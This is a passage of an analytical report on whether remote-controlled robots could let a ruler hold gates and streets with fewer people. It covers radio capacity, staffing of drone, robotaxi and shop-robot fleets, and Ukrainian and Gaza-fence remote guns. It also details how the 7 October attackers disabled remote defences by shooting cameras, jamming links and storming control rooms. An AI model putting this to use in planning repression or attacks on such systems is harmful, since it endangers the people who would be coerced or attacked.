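C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the channel in hertz, and S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. A radio channel 20 megahertz (MHz) wide, with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, can carry at most 80 megabits per second (Mbit/s), because the logarithm of 16 to base 2 is 4. If one robot's video takes 5 Mbit/s, the channel can carry video from at most 16 robots.

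Doubling the signal strength raises the capacity only from 80 to about 99 Mbit/s, enough for three more robots. Interference such as jamming raises the noise. If the noise becomes 15 times stronger, the capacity falls to 20 Mbit/s, enough for only four robots.

Networks can partly overcome the limit by reusing frequencies at masts far enough apart and by using several antennas to send more than one data stream at once. But robots crowded into one district have to share the capacity of its masts.

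Mobile operators also reserve most of their networks' capacity for downloads, because they expect people to download films, but a robot mostly uploads video. On the three main American networks in Minneapolis, Fezeu and colleagues measured average upload speeds of 47 to 78 Mbit/s, against 263 to 570 Mbit/s for downloads. They found that streaming from one camera was feasible most of the time, though occasional long delays worried them. Several cameras and a laser scanner together would probably strain the network, because the scanner alone produces at least 277 Mbit/s before compression.

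Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2023), in *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks*, modelled what happens when several remotely driven vehicles share one mast. They used the car and telecoms industry's requirements, in which each vehicle has four cameras that together send 32 Mbit/s, and 99 per cent of the data must arrive within 100 ms. The industry wants networks to support ten such vehicles per square kilometre.

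With the most common 5G settings, a single vehicle needed about 60 MHz of spectrum. At about six vehicles per square kilometre, only networks with 100 MHz and an unusually large share of capacity for uploads could meet the requirement. At about twelve per square kilometre, even those networks delivered only a little over half the data on time. That density became feasible when each vehicle cut its video to 4.5 Mbit/s for all four cameras, but networks with the most common settings still needed 80 MHz.

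This limit hardly affects robots at fixed posts, such as gates, because they can use cables. If 1,000 gates each send 5 Mbit/s, the total is 5 Gbit/s, half the capacity of one standard fibre line.

Moving robots are harder to serve, but not all of them need to send video at once. In the earlier example of 500 robots that each need three minutes of help an hour, 25 robots across the country are sending video at any moment. During unrest, when each robot needs help for half of every hour, 50 robots in one city send 25 feeds, or 125 Mbit/s, which the masts of a whole city could handle. If the 50 robots converge on one square, they need more than the 80 Mbit/s of the example channel, and any crowd uploading video from its phones is using the same masts. A government can order the network operator to give its robots priority, but it then depends on that operator.

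### Radio, satellite and cable

The table compares the main types of link in general terms. The delays are for the link alone, without cameras, screens or people.

| Link | Range | One-way delay | Exposure to jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | Hundreds of metres among buildings, several kilometres in the open | A few ms | High |
| Mesh, in which robots pass on each other's signals | Grows with each relay | A few ms more per relay | High, but signals can take another route |
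| Mobile network | Wherever there are masts | Usually tens of ms | Moderate to high |
| Low-orbit satellite | Almost anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Usually tens of ms | Moderate |
| Geostationary satellite | About a third of the globe | At least 240 ms | Moderate |
| Fibre-optic tether | The length of the cable, at most some tens of kilometres | Under 1 ms | None, but the cable can break |

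A mesh network solves the range problem but uses up capacity. A robot that receives and relays a video feed on the same channel uses that channel twice, so one relay can halve the number of feeds the channel carries. A tether avoids both problems, but it works better in open country than on a street, where cars run over it and it catches on corners.

Ukrainian forces use several of these links for their ground robots, choosing by range, terrain and jamming. Jorge Rivero wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that they still struggle to keep a reliable connection, partly because their own side's equipment interferes with it. The Starlink satellite service sometimes gives them as little as 10 Mbit/s, which results in poor video.

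Links also fail without jamming. Rivero, a retired US Marine, drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013. His team regularly lost contact with it behind buildings and in ditches, and this was the most common reason their missions failed. The team leader then had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

Even with good reception, the work was slow. On one mission Rivero took almost forty minutes to move the robot down a shallow ravine. None of its four cameras showed the ground just in front of the tracks, so he had to stop every few metres and switch between them.

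A ruler at home can build extra masts in advance, but radio signals are worst in the stairwells, cellars and courtyards where police search for people. When the link fails there, someone has to go in person, as the team leader did.

### Why weak links lead to more autonomy

Designers who can't rely on a link usually make the robot do more by itself. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes remote driving as extremely sensitive to delay and bandwidth, and remote assistance as slightly less demanding. An operator giving remote assistance can send "go round the lorry on the left" without needing to see each turn of the wheel, and the instruction still works if it arrives half a second late.

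*TEAR* (2026) applies the same reasoning to robots that handle objects. In its simulations, longer delays mainly slowed the operator, and moderate data loss did little harm, but severe loss made the task fail more often. The system therefore keeps a trained control program on the robot for when the connection deteriorates.

Autonomy that lets a robot keep working through a ten-minute loss of signal also lets it work for ten minutes without an operator's attention. A ruler who prepares his robots for bad links therefore needs fewer operators per robot.

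It is hard to decide how a robot should treat people while its link to the operator is down. Driverless taxis stop somewhere safe and wait, which usually does nothing worse than block a lane. But if a robot holding back a crowd does the same, anyone who can break the link can get past it. The robot could instead keep using force as its software decides, but then it would no longer be under remote control.

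Robots at a fixed post have a third option, which is to lock the gate. A locked gate needs no signal or judgement, so the robots can lose contact for a while without letting anyone through. But it also blocks the ruler's own lorries, and he can't keep a bridge or main road closed for long without halting the city he is trying to run.

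## Staffing records of remote fleets

Most tests of how many robots one person can run lasted minutes, and nobody had to cover a night shift, repair a robot or replace a colleague who fell ill. Organisations that run remote fleets every day have to do all of this, and some have published how many people it takes. Their fleets range from armed drones with two people at the controls of each aircraft to driverless taxis with one person on duty for dozens of cars.

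### Reaper drones

Two people control each Reaper in flight. The pilot flies the aircraft, and the sensor operator runs its cameras and other sensors. The US Air Force measures its drone capacity in combat lines. One line is the ability to keep a drone over a region almost continuously, and it includes the flights there and back. The Air Force flew 33 lines with its remotely piloted aircraft in 2008 and 60 in 2015, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress.

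In 2008 the Air Force calculated how many crews some of its units needed, but it left out part of the crews' work and then operated with fewer crews than it had calculated. After GAO's 2014 audit *Air Force* drew attention to this, the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews per combat line in November 2015. Ten two-person crews make 20 people, not counting those who repair the aircraft or analyse its video.

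Ten crews are more than twice what the staffing factor of 4.2 employees per position would suggest. If each crew works 40 hours a week, ten crews supply 400 hours of work to cover a 168-hour week. Some of the extra hours go to training and leave, and some to overlap, since a replacement drone has to set off before the one it relieves turns back. In 2017 the Air Force also decided that squadrons should spend regular periods away from combat, because their crews, who fight from bases in the United States, had been doing so without a break.

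A Reaper mission uses one crew at an overseas airfield for take-off and landing and another in the United States to fly the rest by satellite. GAO notes that this arrangement puts fewer people overseas. It does not reduce the number of people a Reaper needs, because the rest of the staff work elsewhere and the handover requires an extra crew.

The Reaper flies itself between waypoints but still has a crew of two. Much of their work is watching the ground, interpreting what they see and sometimes firing a weapon, none of which an autopilot does. A ruler who kept a Reaper over each of 1,000 posts would need 20,000 aircrew, compared with 4,800 guards. One Reaper can watch a whole district, so nobody would use them that way, but the comparison shows how little labor remote control saves when people still do the watching.

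The Air Force also struggled to find crews. In September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots for 1,652 funded posts, and 919 sensor operators for 1,277. Over the previous five years it had met its recruitment target for pilots once and had never met its target for sensor operators. It offered pilots retention bonuses of up to $35,000. Training a crew took about a year, and the school was short of instructors, partly because the Air Force had based the number it needed on a 49-day course that had since grown to 83 days. In May 2024 officials told GAO that the Air Force now had enough people because of high retention.

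Flying a Reaper takes a year of training, which makes it hard to expand a remote force during a crisis. Simpler remote jobs take less training, but Motional, a driverless-taxi company, still spends about 60 days preparing the people who advise its cars.

### Waymo's 70 agents

Driverless taxis have a far lower ratio of staff to machines. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Only the American staff handle collisions and deal with the police. Waymo was still using agents in all three places in August, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026).

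The 70 Waymo agents are those on duty at one time. Jalopnik confused this number with the size of the whole workforce in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026). Aurora told Senator Markey that its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week, so filling one seat around the clock takes four people, not counting leave. Tesla's remote staff typically spend 7.5 hours of each shift at the desk, so at five shifts a week each seat takes about 4.5 people. At 4.2 to 4.8 people per seat, Waymo would need roughly 290 to 340 agents to keep 70 on duty.

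These agents respond to requests from the cars but don't watch them in between. Any free agent with the right training can take a request, such as checking whether the cabin is clean or suggesting a way around an obstacle. An exchange usually lasts only seconds, and in the great majority of cases the car resolves the matter before the agent replies. Waymo also has a tool that lets an American specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February nobody had used it outside training. One agent can serve many cars because each needs help only rarely or briefly, as the fan-out formula would predict.

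The 3,000 cars also include those that are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, or 23,800 miles an hour. If a moving car averages 15 mph, about 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment, and the ratio of staff to moving cars is 1:23. At 10 mph it would be 1:34.

It is harder to say how much the cars depend on their agents. No company told Markey how often its vehicles request help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, and Waymo treats the number as a trade secret. The staffing ratio can't settle the matter, because seventy agents working without pause could give one minute of attention for every 5.7 miles the fleet drives. If each answer took 15 seconds, the cars could request help every 1.4 miles and the agents would still keep up. A commentary quoted by the website Human Progress nevertheless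 took the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help. Koopman, a researcher on the safety of driverless vehicles, argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the real question is whether car and assistant are safe together.

Other fleets have needed many more people per car. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 1.5 workers supporting each taxi, according to *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026). The *New York Times* reported that these workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles. Chinese regulators long required one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to the Human Progress commentary, but have since relaxed the rule. That ratio reflected what the regulators considered safe, so it doesn't measure how many operators the cars needed.

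The 70 agents are also only a small part of the staff who keep the cars running. In its reply to Markey, Waymo mentions mechanics, electricians, security guards and people who clean the cars and prepare them for passengers. By September 2026 the fleet had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles, and each depot had about 70 workers, according to Jalopnik. Waymo was operating in at least 11 cities, so one depot in each would mean 770 depot workers, more than twice the estimated number of agents. If the 70 workers at each depot are only one shift, the total would be closer to 3,700, or almost one per car.

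Waymo's ratio also comes from ordinary days. Driverless cars blocked traffic in San Francisco during a blackout in December 2025, and again on 4 July 2026, when fireworks and traffic jams disrupted them and many ran out of charge. Missy Cummings, whose study of drone operators measured how long machines wait for an operator's attention, told Colorado Politics that protests, motorcades and road closures in Washington could stop driverless cars in the same way.

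Zoox, another taxi company, told Markey that it watches how busy its remote staff are. If they have too much to do, it can bring in more people, pass work to another centre or put fewer taxis on the road. Withdrawing taxis loses the company some fares, but a ruler who withdraws robots from a city in revolt loses the streets they were holding.

### Police drones with one pilot

Police drones do work closer to what a ruler would need to coerce a population. In many American cities, a drone now takes off from a rooftop when someone calls 911, and a pilot at a desk watches its video. By February 2026, more than 1,000 public safety agencies, including fire services, held drone waivers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026).

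These waivers used to require one pilot for each drone that flew out of the pilot's sight, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA relaxed this in September 2025, when it allowed the Las Vegas police to let one pilot oversee up to four drones at once. Twelve more agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police, received the same permission in March 2026, according to *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* by Skydio, which makes the drones. The digital-rights group EFF explains that automated flight lets one operator "fly" several drones.

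Four drones per pilot is a legal maximum, and pilots may seldom fly that many. One of the first practical uses listed in Skydio's *Multi-Drone Operations* is sending a second drone to take over from one already at the scene. The pilot then has two drones in the air but is still watching one place, much like the overlap in a Reaper's combat line. Skydio also warns that police forces need rules for keeping the pilot aware of every drone and for deciding when not to fly several at once.

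In Dallas, drones have not replaced the officers who go to the scene. Police officers fly the drones, which are kept in eight docks on fire station roofs, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*. In one case, a caller reported an angry man waving a gun. The drone pilot saw that he was holding a phone and told the patrols, who switched off their sirens but still went to him.

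Fernández's *Called 911?* quotes Brandon Henderson, a defence lawyer in Cleveland, as saying that a drone "cannot make an arrest, secure a scene". When a boy went missing in St Louis, drones searched some places while officers searched others, and an officer on foot found him. But the St Louis police hope that a drone can sometimes answer a call instead of an officer. That would save staff when someone only needs to look, such as when a reported crowd has already gone home.

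Private security firms claim better ratios. Sunflower Labs has FAA permission for one pilot to supervise six drones in the air at once. The company says each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so one pilot can support at least 18 installed drones. That requires a pilot on duty 24 hours a day, which takes four or five people, so the actual ratio is about four drones per employee, not counting any guard who responds to alarms.

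### Shop robots with pilots in Manila

Telexistence, a company in Tokyo, has put robot arms in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores to restock drinks. About 60 workers in Manila monitor the robots around the clock, according to a *Rest of World* report quoted by Human Progress. The robots work by themselves most of the time, and the workers take direct control only when something goes wrong. If a robot drops a can, for example, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and moves the arm by joystick.

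Estimates of how often the robots need human help vary. NVIDIA, which supplies their computer chips, says they restock without help more than 98 per cent of the time, while RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) puts the failure rate at about 4 per cent. A busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day, so even a 2 per cent failure rate means at least 20 calls for help a day.

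It is unclear whether the robots save any human work. Telexistence said in 2022 that each robot replaced one to three hours of work a day, as Bloomberg reported, which comes to 300 to 900 hours a day across 300 shops. If the 60 people in Manila are the whole staff and work 40 hours a week, they work about 340 hours a day in total. If 60 people are on duty at all times, the total is 1,440 hours a day, more than the robots save. Both staffing figures are uncertain because the same staff may look after other robots.

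Telexistence gains in other ways, because operating robots remotely lets it hire cheaper workers more easily. Japan is short of workers, and the operators in Manila earn only about $250 to $315 a month, according to RoboHorizon. A ruler could make a similar gain by moving guards off dangerous streets, but he would still need almost as many people.

### Autonomy and distance compared

The table orders the fleets roughly from least to most autonomous. The estimates use a staffing factor of 4.2 to 4.8.

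| Fleet | What the machine does alone | Operators on duty | Total operators | Missing from the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Flies between waypoints | Two per aircraft | At least 20 per combat line | Mechanics, video analysts |
| Police drones, older waivers | Varies | 1:1 | Not published | Officers who go to the scene |
| Police drones, newer waivers | Takes off and flies to a call | Up to 1:4 | Not published | Officers at the scene; how often one pilot flies four |
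| Sunflower Labs security drones | Flies its patrol | Up to 1:6 in the air | Four or five per 18 drones (estimate) | Guards who respond, technicians |
| Telexistence shop robots | Restocks 96 to 98 per cent of the time | 1:5 to about 1:24 (estimate) | About 60, or more if that is one shift | Technicians, shop staff |
| Waymo taxis | All the driving | 1:43 for the fleet, about 1:23 for moving cars (estimate) | 290 to 340 (estimate) | Depot workers, mechanics |

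The number of machines per operator rises as the machines do more by themselves. Distance between operator and machine does not appear to have a similar effect. A Reaper has a crew of two even when the crew is on another continent. Waymo uses agents in the Philippines and the United States but keeps its operator-to-vehicle ratios secret, so outsiders can't compare the sites.

These fleets do very different jobs, so the table alone can't prove that autonomy caused the difference. Changes within one kind of fleet are better evidence. Police pilots went from handling one drone each to as many as four once software could fly them. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent by early 2026, after its cars became better at changing lanes. These are shares, not counts, but they suggest that better software removed most requests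 of this kind.

Autonomy reduces staffing only when it takes over the task that occupies the staff. The Reaper's autopilot flies the aircraft, but the crew is there to watch and decide. Likewise, the operator of a checkpoint robot is there to deal with the people who argue.

If a robot at each of 1,000 posts needed as little help as a Waymo taxi, though, one operator could handle 43 robots. The ruler would need 24 operators on duty at a time and about 115 in all. Depot staff at Waymo's estimated rate would add between 200 and 1,000 people. The total would be roughly 300 to 1,100, compared with 4,800 guards, a reduction of more than three-quarters even at the high end.

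Robots guarding gates at night may often be able to match Waymo's ratio, because they have little to do but watch and raise an alarm. But Waymo's passengers have chosen to ride, and most other drivers are trying to avoid a crash. None of these fleets comes near Waymo's ratio while controlling people against their will.

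## Remote-controlled ground weapons in Ukraine and at the Gaza fence

Ukraine and Israel have both put remote-controlled guns where they would otherwise have posted soldiers. Ukraine mounts them on ground robots (UGVs) that drive to the front and back. Israel mounted them on fixed towers along its border with Gaza. In both places the operators were trying to stop people who were determined to get past, a task that taxi and shop robots don't have.

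### More missions, more crews

Ukrainian ground robots completed about 2,900 missions in November 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's robot army is exploding in size*, 2026) and 31,398 in October 2026, nearly eleven times as many (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The figures come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry. Слово и дело's Russian-language report *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) lists them month by month, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) gives the number of military units using the robots.

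| Month | Missions | Units using ground robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |
| July 2026 | 19,935 | Not given | – |
| October 2026 | 31,398 | Not given | – |

Between January and May, the number of missions and the number of units both nearly doubled, so each unit ran about as many missions as before. The army ran more missions by setting up more crews, and there is no sign that each crew did more.

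The vast majority of the missions are supply runs. Driving a lorry or pickup near the front has become close to suicidal because of small explosive drones, which pilots steer into their targets using an onboard camera. So robots now take much of the food, water and ammunition forward and bring many of the wounded back.

Nobody outside the Ukrainian government checks the mission count. Units log each successful mission in the army's own software and earn points that they can spend on equipment, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. The total excludes failed trips. One Ukrainian officer said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

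Official counts of Russian robots conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's total since 2022 was only 3,213. A robot can survive a hit, which may explain part of the gap.

### The robot at the crossroads

In 2025 a single robot with a heavy machine gun guarded a contested crossroads for 45 days, and the Ukrainian army says that no Russian got past it. The robot, a tracked Droid TW 12.7 made by the Ukrainian firm DevDroid, belonged to NC13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground robots. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, which includes the brigade, explained in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that aerial drones watched the approaches and reported any movement, and an operator about ten kilometres away then fired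 the gun.

Over the 45 days, the robot drove to the crossroads each morning and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. NC13's commander, call sign Makar, described what seems to be the same robot in Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026) and said it went on duty "nearly every day". The infantry team it replaced would have had to hold the position at night as well.

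The evidence for the robot's success comes from people with a reason to praise it. Makar gave the first account in an interview with DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer, according to Euromaidan Press's *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The corps published its own report, with footage, in December 2025, but Business Insider (2025) could not verify the footage's location or date.

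The sources disagree even on the dates. The spokesperson placed the operation in the summer, while Kyiv Post, whose reporter visited the brigade in November 2025, gives late October and early November, a period shorter than 45 days. The officer who confirmed the story to that reporter served in the same brigade. It is plausible that a robot guarded the crossroads, since reporters have seen the brigade's robots at work, but the claim that no Russian got past it rests on the word of the unit that operated it.

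### Positions taken without infantry

In December 2024 Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv with ground robots and about 50 aerial drones. *Wall Street Journal* reporters watched footage of the attack that Ukraine supplied, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*. 404 Media dates the attack to December 2025, but Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, discussed an all-robot Ukrainian assault in June 2025. Red Diamond attributes the success to extensive rehearsals by operators who each ran several machines. Mud stopped two of the machines, and Russian fire destroyed none. A Khartiia spokesperson told the *Journal* that soldiers then went in to secure the position and found Russian corpses.

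In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots, in a post quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026). According to the post, aerial drones and ground robots carrying explosives attacked the soldiers' dugout, and the survivors gave up as another robot approached. Aerial drones then guided the prisoners to Ukrainian lines. The brigade said that the operation had taken place "without infantry". In an interview with Liuksikov (2025), *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, Makar said that infantry moved into the captured position within 15 minutes of the robots' attack, without firing a shot.

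The Lowy Institute also reports that three Russians surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026. It says this was probably the first recorded case, although the brigade had claimed one six months earlier. Both accounts appear to come from the Ukrainian side.

In February 2026 one of Khartiia's regiments cleared a Russian strongpoint near Kupiansk without sending infantry into it (Asia Times, 2026). The largest reported attack came in the autumn, when Russian social media channels said that 28 armed robots had attacked near Lyman and that Russian troops had driven them back (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Neither the attack nor its defeat has been confirmed. The channels had an incentive to claim a Russian victory, but little reason to invent a Ukrainian robot force.

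George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the fighting, told Asia Times that armies will always need infantry to occupy and control ground. He added that someone still has to reload an armed robot by hand. If a round jams, the robot is useless until a person clears it, though engineers have begun fitting some robots with remote reloading systems.

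### The people behind one robot

A reporter for CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline* followed a supply run in which the 92nd Assault Brigade used four people to make one delivery by robot. One soldier drove the robot while a co-pilot navigated. A third had taken it towards the front in a van, with a shotgun to defend it against drones. The fourth flew a small drone overhead, because Russian jamming often cuts off satellite navigation and the team steers by the drone's video instead. This count excludes the company commander and the engineers, who spend about a week adapting each new robot.

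On the way back the team saw another of its robots broken down on the road. It sent out a third robot with a hook to tow the broken one home. Other units have to recover their robots on foot. Soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to free a robot stuck in mud, according to Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

Some support staff serve many robots at once. Ukrainian brigades put a workshop of ten to twelve people in each unmanned systems battalion, according to Jorge Rivero's article for the Modern War Institute. In the 3rd Assault Brigade's operations centre, Kyiv Post met a woman whose main job was to watch more than 25 video feeds. But six or more parts of the brigade typically have to plan together to evacuate one wounded soldier by robot.

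Slow trips also keep crews occupied. The Lowy Institute cites a unit whose robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip. With a driver and a navigator, each trip took almost ten person-hours, not counting time spent charging batteries or replacing tracks. Pilots in the 42nd Mechanized Brigade regularly wait hours for Russian drones to leave the area and can do little else in the meantime, according to Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*.

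Training takes a few days to several months. NC13's course lasts six weeks. The 33rd Brigade gave a 54-year-old soldier a few days of instruction near the front, and he learned the rest on missions. A ruler short of operators in a crisis could probably train drivers this way, but operating a gun is harder. Makar said it is more difficult to train a remote machine gunner than an ordinary one.

Guns that stay in one place need far fewer operators. Ukrainska Pravda describes dug-in robots that wait for days, scan an area by themselves and alert a person when something moves, so one operator can cover three or four sectors from a shelter. This is a unit's description of its own practice, without measurements, but it is close to the 1:5 ratio for quiet fixed posts. At 1:3 or 1:4, a ruler with 1,000 posts would need 1,200 to 1,600 operators instead of 4,800 guards, not counting support staff.

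### Replacing 30 per cent of the infantry

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units that use robots heavily could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and up to 80 per cent fewer later. The 3rd Assault Brigade intends to replace about 30 per cent of its infantry with robots, according to TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare*. Both seem at odds with RAND's judgement that remote operation does not drastically reduce personnel.

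Biletskyi was talking only about infantry, while RAND was talking about everyone, so both could be right. Suppose 100 robots take over the work of 300 infantrymen. If each robot has its own crew of four, like the one on the supply run, the brigade needs 400 people to replace 300. If the robots are dug in and one operator runs four of them, 25 operators must be on duty at a time, which takes 120 in all. The brigade needs fewer people overall in that case if it takes fewer than 180 others to move, repair and reload the robots and fly the drones overhead.

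Soldiers who run the robots mostly agree with RAND. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in July 2025, "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk" (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*). Makar believes robots could take over up to 80 per cent of an infantryman's tasks, but he says they do not replace people, because people have to run, maintain and improve them.

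Supply robots seem to save many more people, but only where soldiers would otherwise carry the loads on foot. The 3rd Assault Brigade reportedly moved more than 200 tonnes by robot in one month, which the Lowy Institute compares to 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kilograms each. About 330 soldiers could do that work if each carried one load a day. Before drones made the roads too dangerous, armies supplied their positions by lorry and pickup, and a pickup needs only a driver and perhaps a guard. A ruler's lorries can still use the roads in his own country, so robots would save him very few people.

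He would also gain less from reducing casualties, because police and guards in a country at peace seldom die at work. Ukraine's General Staff credits ground robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 per cent, and an army that loses fewer soldiers has fewer to replace.

Yuliia Trybushna of NUMO Robotics, a Ukrainian company, estimated that replacing soldiers in most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year. Ukraine planned to field 50,000 in 2026. Many of the robots are needed to replace those destroyed by Russian drones, and a ruler facing an unarmed population would lose far fewer.

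### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel had years of experience with remote guns at fixed posts. NPR's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) reported from the base at Nahal Oz, next to Gaza, where soldiers in a windowless room watched live video of Gaza around the clock. A nearby watch post carried a camera and a machine gun, and soldiers controlled both from a military observation room a couple of miles away.

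Israel later built a $1.1 billion barrier along the whole border, about 65 km, with radar, cameras, underground defences and remote-controlled weapons. Surveillance towers stood roughly every two kilometres, according to The Independent's *The 'kamikaze' weapons Israel's soldiers will fear most in Gaza*.

Reliable figures for the number of operators are hard to find, but the spacing of the towers implies there were about 33 towers. If one soldier watched each tower at all times, that would take 33 people on duty and about 160 in all. Two guards at every tower would take about 320. The larger reduction was in the troops behind the fence. Because the army relied on the barrier, it stationed few soldiers near the border and moved forces to the West Bank, according to Israeli officials quoted in Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* (2023).

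### The morning of 7 October 2023

At about 6:30 in the morning Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, began firing rockets, and soldiers along the border took shelter. Snipers shot out cameras while drones attacked the towers and their guns. Rubin and Morris report in *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* that security experts who studied the footage counted more than 100 drones. Hamas said it had used 35, but that figure covers only single-use attack drones. At least 1,500 militants then crossed the barrier at some 30 places.

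The remote guns did not all fail at once. Soldiers killed some of the attackers with them, but hundreds more arrived within minutes.

The militants also attacked the people and equipment that the guns depended on. They hit at least seven military posts and stormed the bases where observers worked. About 30 gunmen took the base at Nahal Oz and held it for seven hours, a surviving lookout told Israeli television. Near Kibbutz Re'im, the army's regional command centre lost its communications, its antennas and the systems that ran the fence's sensors, according to reserve officer Alon Eviatar. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, says the attackers jammed communications from the southern headquarters so that it could not raise the alarm. The army did not report a "combined attack" until 8:06.

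The training base at Zikim was connected to a separate command centre and still had working radios and telephones. When a rocket hit the base, the duty officer called the brigade's commander, who drove there at once. Seven of his soldiers died, but they held the base. Zikim may have differed from the bases that fell in other ways, including the size of the attack, but it is still the best available evidence that working communications made a difference.

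Remote control was only one cause of the disaster. The attack came on a holiday, and commanders had failed to act on warnings, some of them from the observers themselves. The army and Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, later said their intelligence had relied on technology at the expense of people, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. That weakness in intelligence gathering would have mattered even if soldiers had stood at every gun.

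The attack nevertheless exposed a weakness that any small remote force shares. Suppose the 200 operators who hold a ruler's 1,000 posts, five posts each, work in four rooms. If attackers take one room, he loses 50 operators and 250 posts, whereas losing 50 guards who each stand alone at a gate would leave only 50 gates unguarded. Attackers don't have to enter the room, because the robots also stop responding if the operators take cover or the connection fails.

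Guards on foot are weak in a different way, because attackers can outnumber them and defeat small posts one by one. Two soldiers at a tower could not have stopped hundreds of gunmen. But the soldiers at the next tower can still see, shoot and send a runner when they lose contact with headquarters.

A ruler can reduce the risk by adding control rooms and spreading his operators among them. Each room needs guards, technicians and some spare operators, so he loses part of the saving in people. He would also face a weaker enemy than Israel did, because few populations under an established ruler have the trained fighters, thousands of rockets and time to plan that Hamas had.

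### Policing is a different job

The gun at the Ukrainian crossroads only had to let no one through. At a city checkpoint, most people have a right to pass, so a remote operator has to decide who each person is and whether to believe them, using a camera and perhaps a microphone. A battlefield operator mainly has to decide whether a person is an enemy. Even this is hard enough that Ukraine keeps humans in charge of firing, partly because civilians still live near the front.

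Police also need ways of using force that don't kill. An officer can talk to someone, stand in his way, take his arm or handcuff him, while the Droid has a machine gun. Some Ukrainian robots also carry a two-way speaker that lets an operator tell Russian soldiers to surrender, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Builds Its Ground Robots for the Kill Zone*. If a man hears the order and walks away, the operator can shoot him or let him go. Tear gas or a water cannon would give the operator more choices, but neither can restrain anyone.

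In NPR's *Eyewitnesses in Gaza say Israel is using sniper drones to shoot Palestinians* (2024), more than a dozen people in Gaza described small drones that fire single bullets, and many said they had seen them kill civilians. Adeeb Shaqfa said that one shot his son on a quiet afternoon in Rafah, and then shot the people who went to help him. If the witnesses are right, operators at a distance can kill unarmed people, and a ruler willing to shoot could use such drones to terrorise a neighbourhood. The ruler would need other means to find a particular man, take his papers or make him go to work.

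Robots have not taken over searches and arrests either. The Lowy Institute notes that Ukraine needs soldiers to clear buildings in towns, because machines cannot. The Russians who surrendered in July 2025 walked to the Ukrainian lines to avoid being blown up, and soldiers were waiting there to take them prisoner. A ruler who wanted to arrest 500 people in one night would need officers at every address.

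## The argument that a few operators are easier to keep loyal

Even if robots could hold most of a ruler's gates and squares, he would still depend on their operators. The fourth premise of the claim is that a few operators are easier to keep loyal than an army of guards. The idea grew out of a debate about weapons that need no operators.

### From autonomous weapons to remote control

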